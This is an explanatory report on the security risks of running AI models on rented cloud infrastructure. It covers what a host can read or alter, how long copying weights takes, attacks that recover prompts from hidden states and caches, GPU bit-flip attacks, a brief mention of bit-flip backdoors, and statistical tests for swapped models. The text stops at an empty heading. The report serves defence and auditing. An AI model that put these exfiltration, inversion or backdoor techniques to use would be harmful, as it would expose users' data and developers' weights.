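# Cloud hosts as a trust risk for the AI models they run

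## What does a cloud host do when it runs an AI model?

A cloud host is a company that rents out computers over the internet. Many of the most advanced AI models run on rented computers because large models need great numbers of specialized chips, and few of the companies that train them own enough. A host can usually access whatever its computers are processing, including the model itself, which its maker guards as a trade secret, and everything people type into it. Several of the largest hosts also sell their own AI models, which compete with the ones they run for others. The practical question is how much of a host's conduct a model's maker and users can verify, and how much they have to take on trust.

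Three parties are involved when a hosted model answers a question. The developer trained the model and owns it, as Anthropic owns Claude. The user, a person or a company, sends the question and receives the answer. The host owns or operates the machines the model runs on. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer wants to hide the model from the other two, the user wants to hide questions and answers from the other two, and the host wants to be able to assure both that it cannot see any of this. One company can fill two of these roles. Google, for example, is both developer and host when it runs its Gemini models in its own data centers.

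### From prompt to response

A language model has an architecture, which is a fixed sequence of mathematical operations, and weights, which are the numbers that training produced. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights fill two terabytes. Anyone who copies the weights and knows the architecture can run the model without the developer's help.

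Inference means running a trained model on an input. The input, or prompt, includes the user's question and anything the application adds to it, such as documents, earlier messages and standing instructions. It travels over an encrypted connection to a data center, where software decrypts it and splits it into tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. The tokens go to accelerators, chips that perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The model's weights are already in the accelerators' memory, spread across many chips because a large model does not fit on one.

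*LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how data centers serve language models, divides the work of answering a prompt into two phases. During "prefill", the accelerators process the whole prompt in parallel. During "decoding", they produce the response one token at a time, and for every token they read the weights and the key-value cache from memory. The cache stores intermediate results for all the text so far and can occupy tens of gigabytes for a single long conversation. Material derived from a prompt stays in memory for seconds, or for as long as a conversation lasts, but the weights stay there for as long as the service runs, so someone who wants to copy them can wait for a convenient moment.

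Most rented servers also have a hypervisor beneath all this, which is the host's software for dividing a physical server into virtual machines that each behave like a separate computer. It assigns memory and processor time to every virtual machine, and in conventional designs it can also read the memory it assigns. *Tyche* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025), which describes a research prototype for isolating programs that distrust one another, traces this to an old habit in system design of treating the management of a resource as a justification for access to it. The habit did no harm while one organization controlled the hardware and all the software on it, but in a cloud an outside company controls the most privileged layer. The developer Cohere says in its *Security Model*, the documentation for its encrypted hosting product, that without special protection the infrastructure provider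 "can read anything in host memory".

Hosts do encrypt their customers' data, but at the wrong moments for this purpose. Encryption in storage defeats someone who steals a disk, and encryption in transit defeats someone who taps a cable. Neither covers the computation itself. At each layer the model multiplies numbers that represent the text, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, and adds up the products:

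*yᵢ* = Σⱼ *Wᵢⱼ xⱼ*

With ordinary encryption, a cloud host's machine has to decrypt a model's weights and inputs before it can run the model. If a weight is 3 and the matching input is 2, the chip must multiply them to get 6. Encryption turns the 3 and the 2 into unrelated, random-looking values, and multiplying those gives a result that even the holder of the key cannot use. A developer can keep the key to its stored weights, but it must release that key to the host's machine before the model can answer anything. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that inference requires full access to inputs, outputs and weights. Homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating on encrypted data, would avoid this in principle, but both organizations judged it too immature in 2025 for the scale and speed that AI inference demands.

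### Four hosting arrangements

How much of the machine a host controls depends on what it is renting out.

In a leased data center, or on bare servers, the host supplies the building, power, cooling and network, and often the chips. The developer installs its own operating system and everything above it, so the host does not need to run a hypervisor underneath, but the host keeps physical possession of the hardware. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which draws on the two companies' announcements and filings, reports that in May 2026 Anthropic took all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Taking a whole site removes other tenants, but either company could still run the lower layers of software. SpaceX calls its contracts with Anthropic "Cloud Services Agreements", which could describe either bare servers or virtual machines.

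Anthropic is also setting up data centers under the name Anthropic Direct. Here too, outside partners will secure the sites and power and manage the facilities from day to day, while Anthropic leases the capacity, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which cites the company's share prospectus. A data center that a developer describes as its own may therefore still have another company's technicians in it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) uses the same prospectus to show the scale of the leasing. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin.

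When a developer rents virtual machines, the host also provides the hypervisor, storage, private networks and often the service that holds encryption keys. The developer runs its own inference software inside the virtual machines and loads the weights there. Even if the host has no login to those machines, it can have considerable power over them through the control plane, the administrative interfaces for the whole cloud. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an operator with access to the control plane can shut a machine down, duplicate it or change its security settings from outside.

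In a model service, the host also runs the inference software and sells access to the model through its own interface, as Amazon does with Bedrock, Google with Vertex AI and Microsoft with its Azure AI services. Users sign up with the host and send it their prompts. Some of the models are the host's own and some belong to others. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes this as the difference between owning a model (or having free use of it) and distributing it.

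A cloud host may be technically able to do things with a model that its license doesn't allow. While Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, The Information reported that Microsoft had access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4, whereas Google and Amazon had no access to Anthropic's weights under their agreements. Its sources for both claims were unnamed people familiar with the arrangements. Even under an agreement that denies access, a host whose machines run the model manages the memory that holds the weights, and can reach them unless a technical barrier prevents it.

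Resellers and routers pass requests on to a model that runs elsewhere. A router offers one interface to many models and forwards each prompt to whichever host serves the chosen model. The user's encrypted connection normally ends at the router, which opens a new one to the host, so the router can read prompts and responses but never holds the weights. *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive 'Scale'* (Haranas, 2026) describes how OpenAI sells through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Oracle. A marketplace can handle the order and the bill without receiving any prompts. The company that bills a user may therefore not be the one whose machines run the model.

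One product can also use several of these arrangements at once. Anthropic has built software that distributes its workloads across several clouds and makes of chip, according to Forlini. A Claude user has no obvious way to tell whose computers will process a question.

### Who hosts whom in late 2026

Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and SpaceX has joined them. In its prospectus, Anthropic described its relationship with the three big clouds as "multifaceted and complex". Each of them supplies Anthropic, competes with it, has invested in it and buys its products. SpaceX also competes with Anthropic. In a passage that Willison (2026) highlighted, SpaceX's own prospectus says the company was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II, a site where it also rents capacity to Anthropic. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *'Sell compute because we can't compete'* that SpaceX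 rents computing power to both Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI depended on Microsoft for years but now uses several cloud hosts. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that OpenAI's agreement with Oracle is its largest, ahead of those with Microsoft and Amazon, and that its agreement with the specialist host CoreWeave is much smaller (杨, 2026, *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced a funding round that included $50 billion from Amazon, which now hosts and partly owns two developers that compete with each other and with Amazon. Microsoft's exclusive license to OpenAI's models ended earlier in the year, and in October OpenAI brought them to Google Cloud, which made them available on all three major American clouds (Slashdot, 2026, *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms*).

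Anthropic and OpenAI have both added smaller hosts. Anthropic signed with Volta, a cloud company that was about a week old at the time (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*), and OpenAI signed with TensorWave (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Cape Fear Advisors (2026, *Adding it Up*) found more of Anthropic's suppliers by comparing the company's amended prospectus with its partners' filings.

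| Developer | Host | Does the host have a rival model of its own? | Source, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon | Yes | Forlini, October |
| Anthropic | Google | Yes (Gemini) | Forlini, October |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Yes | Forlini, October |
| Anthropic | SpaceX | Yes (Grok) | Cape Fear Advisors, October |
| Anthropic | Akamai, CoreWeave, Nscale | None known | Cape Fear Advisors, November |
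| Anthropic | Volta | None known | Stanciuc, August |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, Amazon | Yes | 杨, November |
| OpenAI | Google | Yes (Gemini) | Slashdot, October |
| OpenAI | Oracle, CoreWeave | None known | 杨, November |
| OpenAI | TensorWave | None known | Dina, November |
| Google | SpaceX, besides its own data centers | Yes (Grok) | Udinmwen, November |

The table records agreements, which can cover much more capacity than the hosts have delivered. Anthropic has committed at least $276.2 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, but Sean (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic pays only as the hosts deliver the capacity.

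The list may also be incomplete. Cape Fear Advisors counted eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found only four that both sides named in their filings. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai but did not name it in its prospectus; the tie became public because Akamai disclosed it. CoreWeave's tie appeared only in CoreWeave's press releases and an investor presentation. Outsiders have to piece together which companies could be running Claude, and they still can't tell where a particular prompt went.

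### Five actors who could use a host's access

"The host" refers to people with very different powers and motives, and some people who might use the host's access do not work for it.

A single technician has the narrowest reach. Someone who replaces failed parts can touch the hardware but may have no login, while a support engineer may have a login for a few systems. The motive is personal, whether money, curiosity, a grudge or outside pressure. The host and its customers normally share an interest in stopping this person, and the host can limit what any one employee can do. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to give its operators no access to customers' machines, and a third party has reviewed them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that such restrictions are generally hard for outsiders to verify.

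Colluding administrators can get past safeguards that rely on employees checking each other. One approves the access a colleague requested, and another deletes the log entry. Their motives resemble a lone technician's, but a group is harder to assemble and keep quiet, so recruitment by a criminal organization or an intelligence service is a more plausible origin than a shared grievance.

Executives acting for the company are a different problem because they control the safeguards. They can order a change to the hypervisor, the logging rules or the hardware itself, and the engineers who carry it out may think it is routine maintenance. Their motive would be commercial. Anthropic warned investors that its big suppliers might "gain insight" into its operations and its need for computing power, and might use this in their own strategies. That warning concerns what a supplier learns in the normal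 course of business, which is much less intrusive than reading a customer's memory, but the commercial interest is the same. Executives also have the most to lose, since exposure would endanger the whole hosting business and not just one job.

An intruder who takes over part of the host gets the access that part has. A stolen support account may give very little, but control of the hypervisor or the control plane gives close to the host's own power, except for physical access to the machines. The intruder may want to steal weights for profit or for a rival state, or to spy on particular users. The host's honesty is no protection, because the host is a victim and may not know about the intrusion.

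A government can use a legal order to have the host's own staff hand over whatever they are technically able to provide and the law allows it to demand, for a criminal investigation or for intelligence. The host can contest the order in court but must comply if it loses, and some orders forbid it to tell the customer. A host with data centers in several countries is subject to several governments.

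A protection that works well against one of these actors may do little against another. Cohere, for example, built its encrypted service to withstand malicious host software and privileged insiders, whether at the cloud provider or at Cohere itself. It lists attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware among the remaining risks. Needing that access is a serious obstacle for a technician on a night shift, but the company that owns the building can take a server out of its rack and keep it in a laboratory for months.

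## What can a host see while the model runs?

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI assistant to find the weak points in a confidential draft contract. If the server running the model lacks confidential computing (hardware that prevents a machine's owner from accessing data while the chips process it), the contract, the answer and the model's weights must all be there in readable form at some point. Whether the host can read them depends on where they are and on what the host has rented out.

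### One request, from disk to reply

The weights start as files in storage, usually encrypted. Their safety there depends on the key server, which holds the key and controls which machine receives it. For a developer that rents virtual machines, the host's own key server is the most convenient choice. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that, with this setup, an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, edit the key's access policy and decrypt them. On bare servers, the developer can keep the key to itself, so someone who steals a disk can't read the weights. In a model service, the host usually stores the weights and manages the keys.

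The lawyer's prompt arrives encrypted and becomes plain text in the server's main memory. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré explain that the inference program on the server's ordinary processor handles the readable text and the weights, and splits the text into tokens. The answer also passes through memory as plain text before it is sent back. So does any hidden reasoning, the working text that many models produce before they answer and that developers often withhold from users, because the software removes it only when selecting what to send. The program's settings also show the model's architecture, including the number and size of its layers.

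A host that supplies virtual machines or a model service can read all of this, and a router can read the prompt and the answer. On bare servers, the host would have to tamper with the machine, for example by attaching recording equipment to the hardware or by installing altered firmware through the management controller, a small separate computer for restarting and updating a server remotely. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) identify the memory and PCIe (the link between the processor and the accelerators) as two hardware interfaces that need securing.

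All the weights cross the PCIe link to the accelerator when the service starts. A host has to be recording at that point to capture them, but it can restart the machine to make the weights load again. Traffic during a request is much lighter, consisting of tokens, scores for possible next tokens, and commands that tell the accelerator which operation to run next. The order and size of those operations reveal much of the model's architecture. *Hermes Attack* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) rebuilt complete neural networks from recorded PCIe traffic. Those networks were small image classifiers, and a host that controls the hypervisor now has easier ways to get the same data.

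Accelerator memory holds the weights, the key-value cache, and the hidden states, which are the lists of numbers that represent each token after each layer. Without a protected mode on the accelerator, the hypervisor can also read this memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point to debugging features that dump the memory's contents and performance counters, which measure the chip's activity.

The host can keep the key-value cache after the model answers, which saves computation if the lawyer asks a follow-up question. Caches that no longer fit on the accelerator can go to main memory, local disks or remote storage, according to Lockwood's notes on key-value caching. Microsoft says its Azure service normally clears a cache after 5 to 10 minutes without use and always within an hour. An extended option moves cached values to storage beside the accelerators and keeps them for up to 24 hours.

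The chips that share a large model exchange hidden states throughout the calculation, while the weights stay in place. Some services also send whole caches from one machine to another. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators almost always process, move and store these caches unencrypted, because encryption would slow the service too much. OpenAI, however, says it encrypts the cached values it stores. Even when a developer rents bare servers, traffic between them may cross the host's switches, and copying it there takes much less tampering than opening a machine.

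Logs are deliberate copies, made for debugging, billing or detecting abuse. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) notes that users send prompts word for word to the provider's servers, which may keep them in persistent logs. The host keeps the logs of its model service, and a router can keep its own. A developer using virtual machines decides what to log but often saves the logs to the host's storage.

Encryption hides the contract on the outside network but leaves addresses, times and message sizes visible. But many developers let the host's load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, decrypt the traffic. The host's equipment then handles the prompt in plain text before the developer's machine receives it.

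In the table below, "yes" means that software the host already controls is enough, and "tampering" means that the host must alter hardware or firmware or attach equipment.

| What the host might read | Bare servers | Virtual machines | Model service | Router |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Tampering | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prompts and answers | Tampering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden reasoning | Tampering | Yes | Yes | Only if the model's host returns it |
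| Volume and timing of traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only for its own customers |

### How long it takes to copy the weights

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fills one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. The copying time is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 400 gigabits per second, a typical speed for one network port in an AI data center: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 4 × 10¹¹ = 20 seconds.
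- At 1 gigabit per second, a good office connection: 8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

Storing the weights at 16 bits doubles both figures, and real transfers rarely reach full speed. A developer still has good reason to limit outgoing traffic from the machines that hold its weights, because the weights are far larger than the answers those machines send out. A thousand tokens of text take up only a few kilobytes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, an intruder needs more than nine days to send out the terabyte, which gives the developer time to notice.

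The cap works against someone who has to get the weights past the developer's checkpoint, but a host can avoid that checkpoint. It can copy a virtual machine's memory from outside the machine and write the copy to another server in the same building, over a network that the developer neither runs nor monitors. The copy can then stay in the building or leave on a pocket-sized drive. The developer's monitoring would show normal traffic throughout, and any record of the copying would be in the host's logs. With rented virtual machines, the host's own network software may also be what enforces the cap.

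The host would also have to collect the pieces of the model from many chips and assemble them in the right order. This is laborious, but the weights do not change while a version is in service, so the host could spread the work over weeks.

### What partial views reveal

Some people get only part of the data, such as a technician who removes one disk or an intruder who reaches one server out of eight. One-eighth of the weights is not enough to run the model, but a fragment of the intermediate values can be enough to recover a whole prompt.

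Hidden states look like meaningless lists of numbers, and some privacy schemes have relied on that. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, showed that anyone who has the model can turn them back into text. They give the details in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025). The attack uses the fact that these models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker runs the model on every possible first token and keeps the one whose hidden state matches the captured one. With the first token settled, the attacker does the same for the second, and so on. At position *n* the attacker looks for the token *v* that minimizes

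‖*f*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*₋₁, *v*) − *hₙ*‖₁

where *hₙ* is the captured hidden state, *x*₁ to *xₙ*₋₁ are the tokens recovered so far, and *f* is the model up to the layer where the capture took place. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. The match need not be exact, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware, so the attack accepts a candidate that is close enough.

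Guessing one token at a time makes the search practical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token prompts, but the attacker needs at most 5 million guesses. Trying likely tokens first cuts this to about 100 guesses per position, or 5,000 for the whole prompt. Thomas and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, using hidden states from six different layers of two small open models, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They recovered every prompt perfectly from Gemma and between 99.7% and 100% from Llama, depending on the layer. A 50-token prompt typically took about two minutes. Each guess takes more computation on a larger model, but the method doesn't require a small one.

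*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It proves that in a standard language model, two different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same final hidden state. The team also made billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts that did. The proof does not cover models whose numbers have been rounded to save memory, which is common in commercial services, so the successful recoveries are better evidence of practical risk. The proof also implies that the last hidden state alone identifies the whole prompt, but the team had no efficient way to recover the prompt from that state alone. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) instead trains a second network to turn a single hidden state into text with roughly the prompt's meaning.

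Even imperfect recovery of a prompt can reveal its important content. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered up to 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2, an old and small model. Most failures involved common words such as "the", while content words were recovered almost perfectly.

The key-value cache is just as revealing. Luo and colleagues tried to recover the inputs from 1,000 samples of real chatbot conversations using the caches of several small open models. With the right weights, they could do this almost perfectly from the cache of any single layer. Someone who can read the cache needs at most 1.6 million guesses to recover a block of 16 tokens. An outsider who can only time the service's responses has to guess the whole block at once, from up to 10⁸⁰ combinations.

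The attacker needs the right weights, or something close to them. Luo and colleagues also attacked a model that its developer had adapted from a public one, using only the public model's weights. The text they recovered scored 0.89 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, when they used the first layer's cache, but only 0.26 when they used a middle layer's. The attack failed completely with a different model's weights. A technician who steals a disk of cached conversations from a proprietary model therefore has little chance of reading them this way, but a host with that model's weights in memory has everything the attack requires.

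A host that controls the hypervisor can read the prompt directly, without any of this. The research matters more for systems that hide the text but leave the intermediate values exposed. One such design keeps the prompt in a protected processor and sends the heavy calculations to an ordinary accelerator. *SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) reports reconstructing prompts with almost 80% accuracy from the unmasked values that pass between the two. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering more than 97.5% of tokens from unprotected values. Other services divide a model's layers among several companies' machines, and *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) treats each participant as a possible eavesdropper on the others' users.

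Cached tensors also matter for promises about deletion. OpenAI states that its prompt cache stores key-value tensors, "not the tokens themselves". That is accurate, but to anyone with the weights and the decryption key, the tensors are nearly as useful as the text. Some customers pay for zero data retention, a promise not to store prompts and responses after answering a request. For these customers, on models that offer a choice, OpenAI keeps the cache in memory by default, typically for 5 to 10 minutes after its last use and for an hour at most. OpenRouter, which operates a router, does not count a cache as retention when the user asked for it, but treats automatic caching as an open question. A user who wants the contract deleted as soon as the answer arrives should ask about caches as well as logs.

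### What a host learns from metadata

Even without looking at prompts or model weights, a host learns a lot about a developer's business, because it needs much of that information to run the service and bill for it.

In a model service, the host has the customer list, with names, contracts and monthly use. With virtual machines or bare servers it sees less, but it may still recognize large customers that connect from company addresses or over private lines it installed. The host can also use traffic to track growth from week to week, well before the developer publishes any figures. A router sees less of each developer's business, but it can see customers switching between rival models.

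Launches are hard to hide as well. Before releasing a model, a developer reserves extra machines, copies very large new files to them and runs tests with little outside traffic. Electricity use helps distinguish training from inference. Training keeps thousands of chips near full power for weeks, while power use for inference rises and falls with the users' working day.

A host can even estimate what it costs the developer to produce an answer. In an invented example, a developer rents 10,000 accelerators at $3 an hour each, and the host infers from outgoing traffic that they produce 5 million tokens a second. Each accelerator then produces 500 tokens a second, or 1.8 million an hour, so a million tokens cost the developer about $1.67. The host can compare this with the developer's public prices to estimate the developer's profit margin. A real estimate would be rough, partly because hidden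 reasoning uses computing time but doesn't appear in outgoing traffic. A host that counted only outgoing text would therefore underestimate the developer's efficiency, though power use and performance counters would help it correct the error.

Encrypting the memory would hide very little of what a host can learn from the electricity it supplies, the traffic it carries and the bills it sends. A developer can limit what each host learns by spreading its work over several hosts, but this gives more companies a partial view.

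### Leaked prompts and leaked weights

Leaked prompts mostly hurt people outside the AI industry, including some who never used the model. If the lawyer's contract leaks, the client suffers. Batan Arachchige and colleagues write that prompts contain sensitive material, including details of sexual orientation and mental health, computer code and clients' data, which advertisers, criminals and governments, among others, might exploit. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) describes a less direct route, in which someone trains a new model on stolen health records and members of the public later extract names and medical histories by questioning it.

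The damage from one leaked prompt is limited to the people and organizations it concerns, and they can repair some of it. A company can replace a leaked password within minutes, but a patient can't replace a medical history, and a negotiating position loses its value once the other side has read it. The people affected may also never learn of the leak, and then they can't repair any of the damage.

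If a model's weights leak, the developer suffers the first loss. Chrapek and colleagues put the cost of training and fine-tuning alone at tens of millions of dollars, which a thief who copies the weights avoids. The commercial loss shrinks as newer models replace the stolen one, but the danger to the public can last longer. Whoever has the weights escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. For this reason, Pattern Labs and Anthropic repeat the recommendation of RAND, a research institute, that developers of models with dangerous capabilities protect the weights against even the most capable governments.

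A developer cannot recall leaked weights or correct faults in the copy. If a single known company has them, a court can order it to delete them, though proving that no copy remains would be difficult. Once the weights are on the public internet, a court order will not help. Stolen weights can also expose old prompts, because anyone who kept the model's caches or hidden states could use the weights to turn those records back into text.

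## What can a host change, and how would anyone notice?

A host that runs the inference software or can write to the machine's memory can change a model's answers as well as read them. Most such changes still leave a fluent, plausible reply, so a user is unlikely to spot them from a single reply. To detect them, a checker usually has to compare many replies with the intended model's output, using either a copy of the weights or another trusted source of the same model.

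### Seven kinds of tampering

| Change | Possible motive | What users might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Use a smaller or compressed model | Cut costs, or cope with a busy period | Faster replies, more mistakes on hard tasks |
| Alter the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | Promote products or steer opinion | Repeated recommendations, or subjects the model avoids |
| Alter the sampling settings, which control how randomly the software picks each token | Disguise a swapped model | More repetitive or more erratic text |
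| Edit the weights | Damage a product, or plant a hidden behavior | Anything from gibberish to nothing at all until a trigger appears |
| Remove safety filters | Save computation, or win customers the developer would refuse | Answers to requests that the developer blocks |
| Rewrite finished replies | Insert advertising, censor, or mislead a chosen customer | Often nothing, unless someone has the original text |
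| Restore an old version | Avoid the work of updating, or bring back a known weakness | Old errors return and recent knowledge is missing |

In a model service, the host could make most of these changes by editing a configuration file. If the developer runs its own software on rented virtual machines, the host would have to alter memory or stored files from outside. A router has no weights to edit, but it can send requests to a cheaper model, add instructions to the prompt or rewrite the reply.

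Saving money is the most obvious motive. Compressing a model, or quantization, means storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, a model fits on about a quarter as many accelerators. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, also describe a more innocent reason for a swap: a busy provider may send requests to a less loaded variant of the model. In their tests of 8-bit compression, the open model Llama 3 70B scored 77.8% on a broad multiple-choice test, against 78.2% uncompressed, a difference no user would notice. The much smaller Llama 3 8B lost more, falling from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test.

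Developers can miss changes too, even on systems they run themselves. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a bug in its inference service had gone undetected for weeks (Karvonen, Reuter et al., *DiFR*, 2025). The bug kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens, and some English prompts got replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, the kind of clue that someone tampering on purpose would try to avoid leaving.

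### How little a host needs to change

Changing one bit can ruin a small model. In a common 16-bit number format, five bits hold an exponent, and flipping the highest one from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, so large that the values the model adds to it barely affect the result.

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes an attack that flipped bits in a model's memory on a real graphics card without writing to that memory. The attack used Rowhammer, which reads some rows of memory cells so rapidly that charge leaks from neighboring rows and flips bits there. Flipping a single bit in each of five image-recognition models reduced their accuracy by 56% to 80%. Those models are far smaller than a modern language model, so the result doesn't show that one flip would do the same to Claude or GPT.

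Three attacks published in 2026 turned flipped bits into much wider access by targeting page tables, the records of which program may use which part of memory. Changing the right bit lets an attacker's program reach memory that belongs to someone else. Wan's *GeForge* reports unrestricted read and write access from a single flip. GDDRHammer gives an attacker access to all of the main processor's memory, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Both attacks work only if the machine's owner has left off the IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach. GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on. An ordinary program can use it to take control of the whole machine, according to Gururaj Saileshwar, one of its creators, quoted in The Hacker News (2026).

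GPUBreach can also sabotage a model without changing its weights, so a developer who checked only the weights would miss it. The attackers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0% by altering one instruction in cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for multiplying tables of numbers, according to Security Affairs' *GPUBreach exploit uses GPU memory bit-flips to achieve full system takeover*. The same attack leaked a language model's weights.

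Nvidia recommended error-correcting memory as the main defense. It stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. That was enough against the first four attacks, which produced few flips. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, then found a way to produce far more, and gained elevated privileges on a card with error correction switched on. They compared the attacks on the same type of card, the RTX A6000:

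| Attack | Bit flips per gigabyte | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Ruined the accuracy of image-recognition models |
| GeForge | 18 | Access to other programs' memory, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the machine, with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Access to all main memory, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Elevated privileges, with error correction on |

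All five attacks were on workstation cards with GDDR6 memory. Nvidia's A100 and H100 data-center chips use high-bandwidth memory instead. That memory may not be immune, since laboratory tests of an older generation also produced bit flips.

The attackers in these experiments were ordinary programs or other customers, which were not allowed to access the victim's memory and had to change it indirectly. A host that controls the hypervisor can write to unprotected memory directly. It can change a specific weight and restore the original value later. Error correction does not help, because the hardware treats the change as a normal write and updates the check bits to match.

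A host that wanted to keep its customers would do better to add a backdoor than to wreck the model. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *GPUHammer* cites earlier work in which researchers planted backdoors by flipping bits.

### Why honest machines give different answers

Running the same model twice on the same prompt often gives different replies, even if nobody has tampered with it. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the result. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, (1,000 + 1) − 1,000 gives 0, because 1,001 rounds to 1,000. But 1 + (1,000 − 1,000) gives 1. On an accelerator, the order depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many other requests the chip is handling.

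The differences are usually tiny, but when two possible next tokens have almost equal scores, they can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply builds on that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large open model, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different replies. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and never got an exact match with replies from their own copies of the models.

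A checker cannot treat every mismatch as evidence of tampering. Every check needs some tolerance, and a host can hide changes small enough to fall within it.

### Comparing replies with a reference

One approach ignores individual replies and asks whether two large sets of them could have come from the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early version. The checker sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. For any two replies to the same prompt, the checker counts the positions where both have the same token, and uses this as a measure of similarity. The distance between the two sets is

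*D* = *S*(reference, reference) + *S*(service, service) − 2 *S*(reference, service)

where *S* is the average similarity of a pair of replies drawn from the sets in brackets. If both sets come from the same model, *D* should be close to zero.

To decide whether *D* is suspiciously large, the checker can shuffle all the replies together, split them at random into two new sets and calculate *D* again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large *D* gets by chance. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the checker flags the service, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. At that setting, with about 250 replies from each side, the test caught compressed and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4%. (Watermarking subtly biases the choice of words so that the provider can later recognize its own text.)

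Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and the test flagged 11. They had set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so on average the test would have flagged fewer than one if all 31 had served Meta's original models unchanged. All of Perplexity's services failed, and one of them differed from the original about as much as an entirely different model would. Amazon also had several failures, while Microsoft's Azure passed every test. So did Together AI, which Liang co-founded, though the team did not share the results with any provider before publication. A failure shows that a service's replies differ from the original's, but the cause could be compression, a watermark or a software mistake.

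A host that substitutes only some replies is much harder to catch. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large Llama model's replies with replies from a compressed version, the test flagged the mix no more often than it would flag a service that substituted nothing. They also trained programs to tell a compressed model's writing from the original's, but these were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Similar programs can tell entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy.

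Honest differences in settings can cause false alarms. Hosts choose their own temperature (how random the sampling is), default system prompts and repetition penalties. According to *API-TAIL* (2026), they usually don't document these choices. A checker who compares a service with just one reference setup can mistake such a choice for a swapped model. In an experiment in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a newer test flagged 78% of swapped models and only 8% of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61% of cases where the only change was raising the model's reasoning effort (how much work it does before answering) from lowest to highest.

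Users can sometimes run these tests without the weights by using the developer's official service as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested "shadow APIs", which resell access to well-known models, this way. Replies from one reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini differed statistically from the official ones on both mathematics and science questions. This comparison still requires trusting whoever runs the official service.

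### Replaying the calculation

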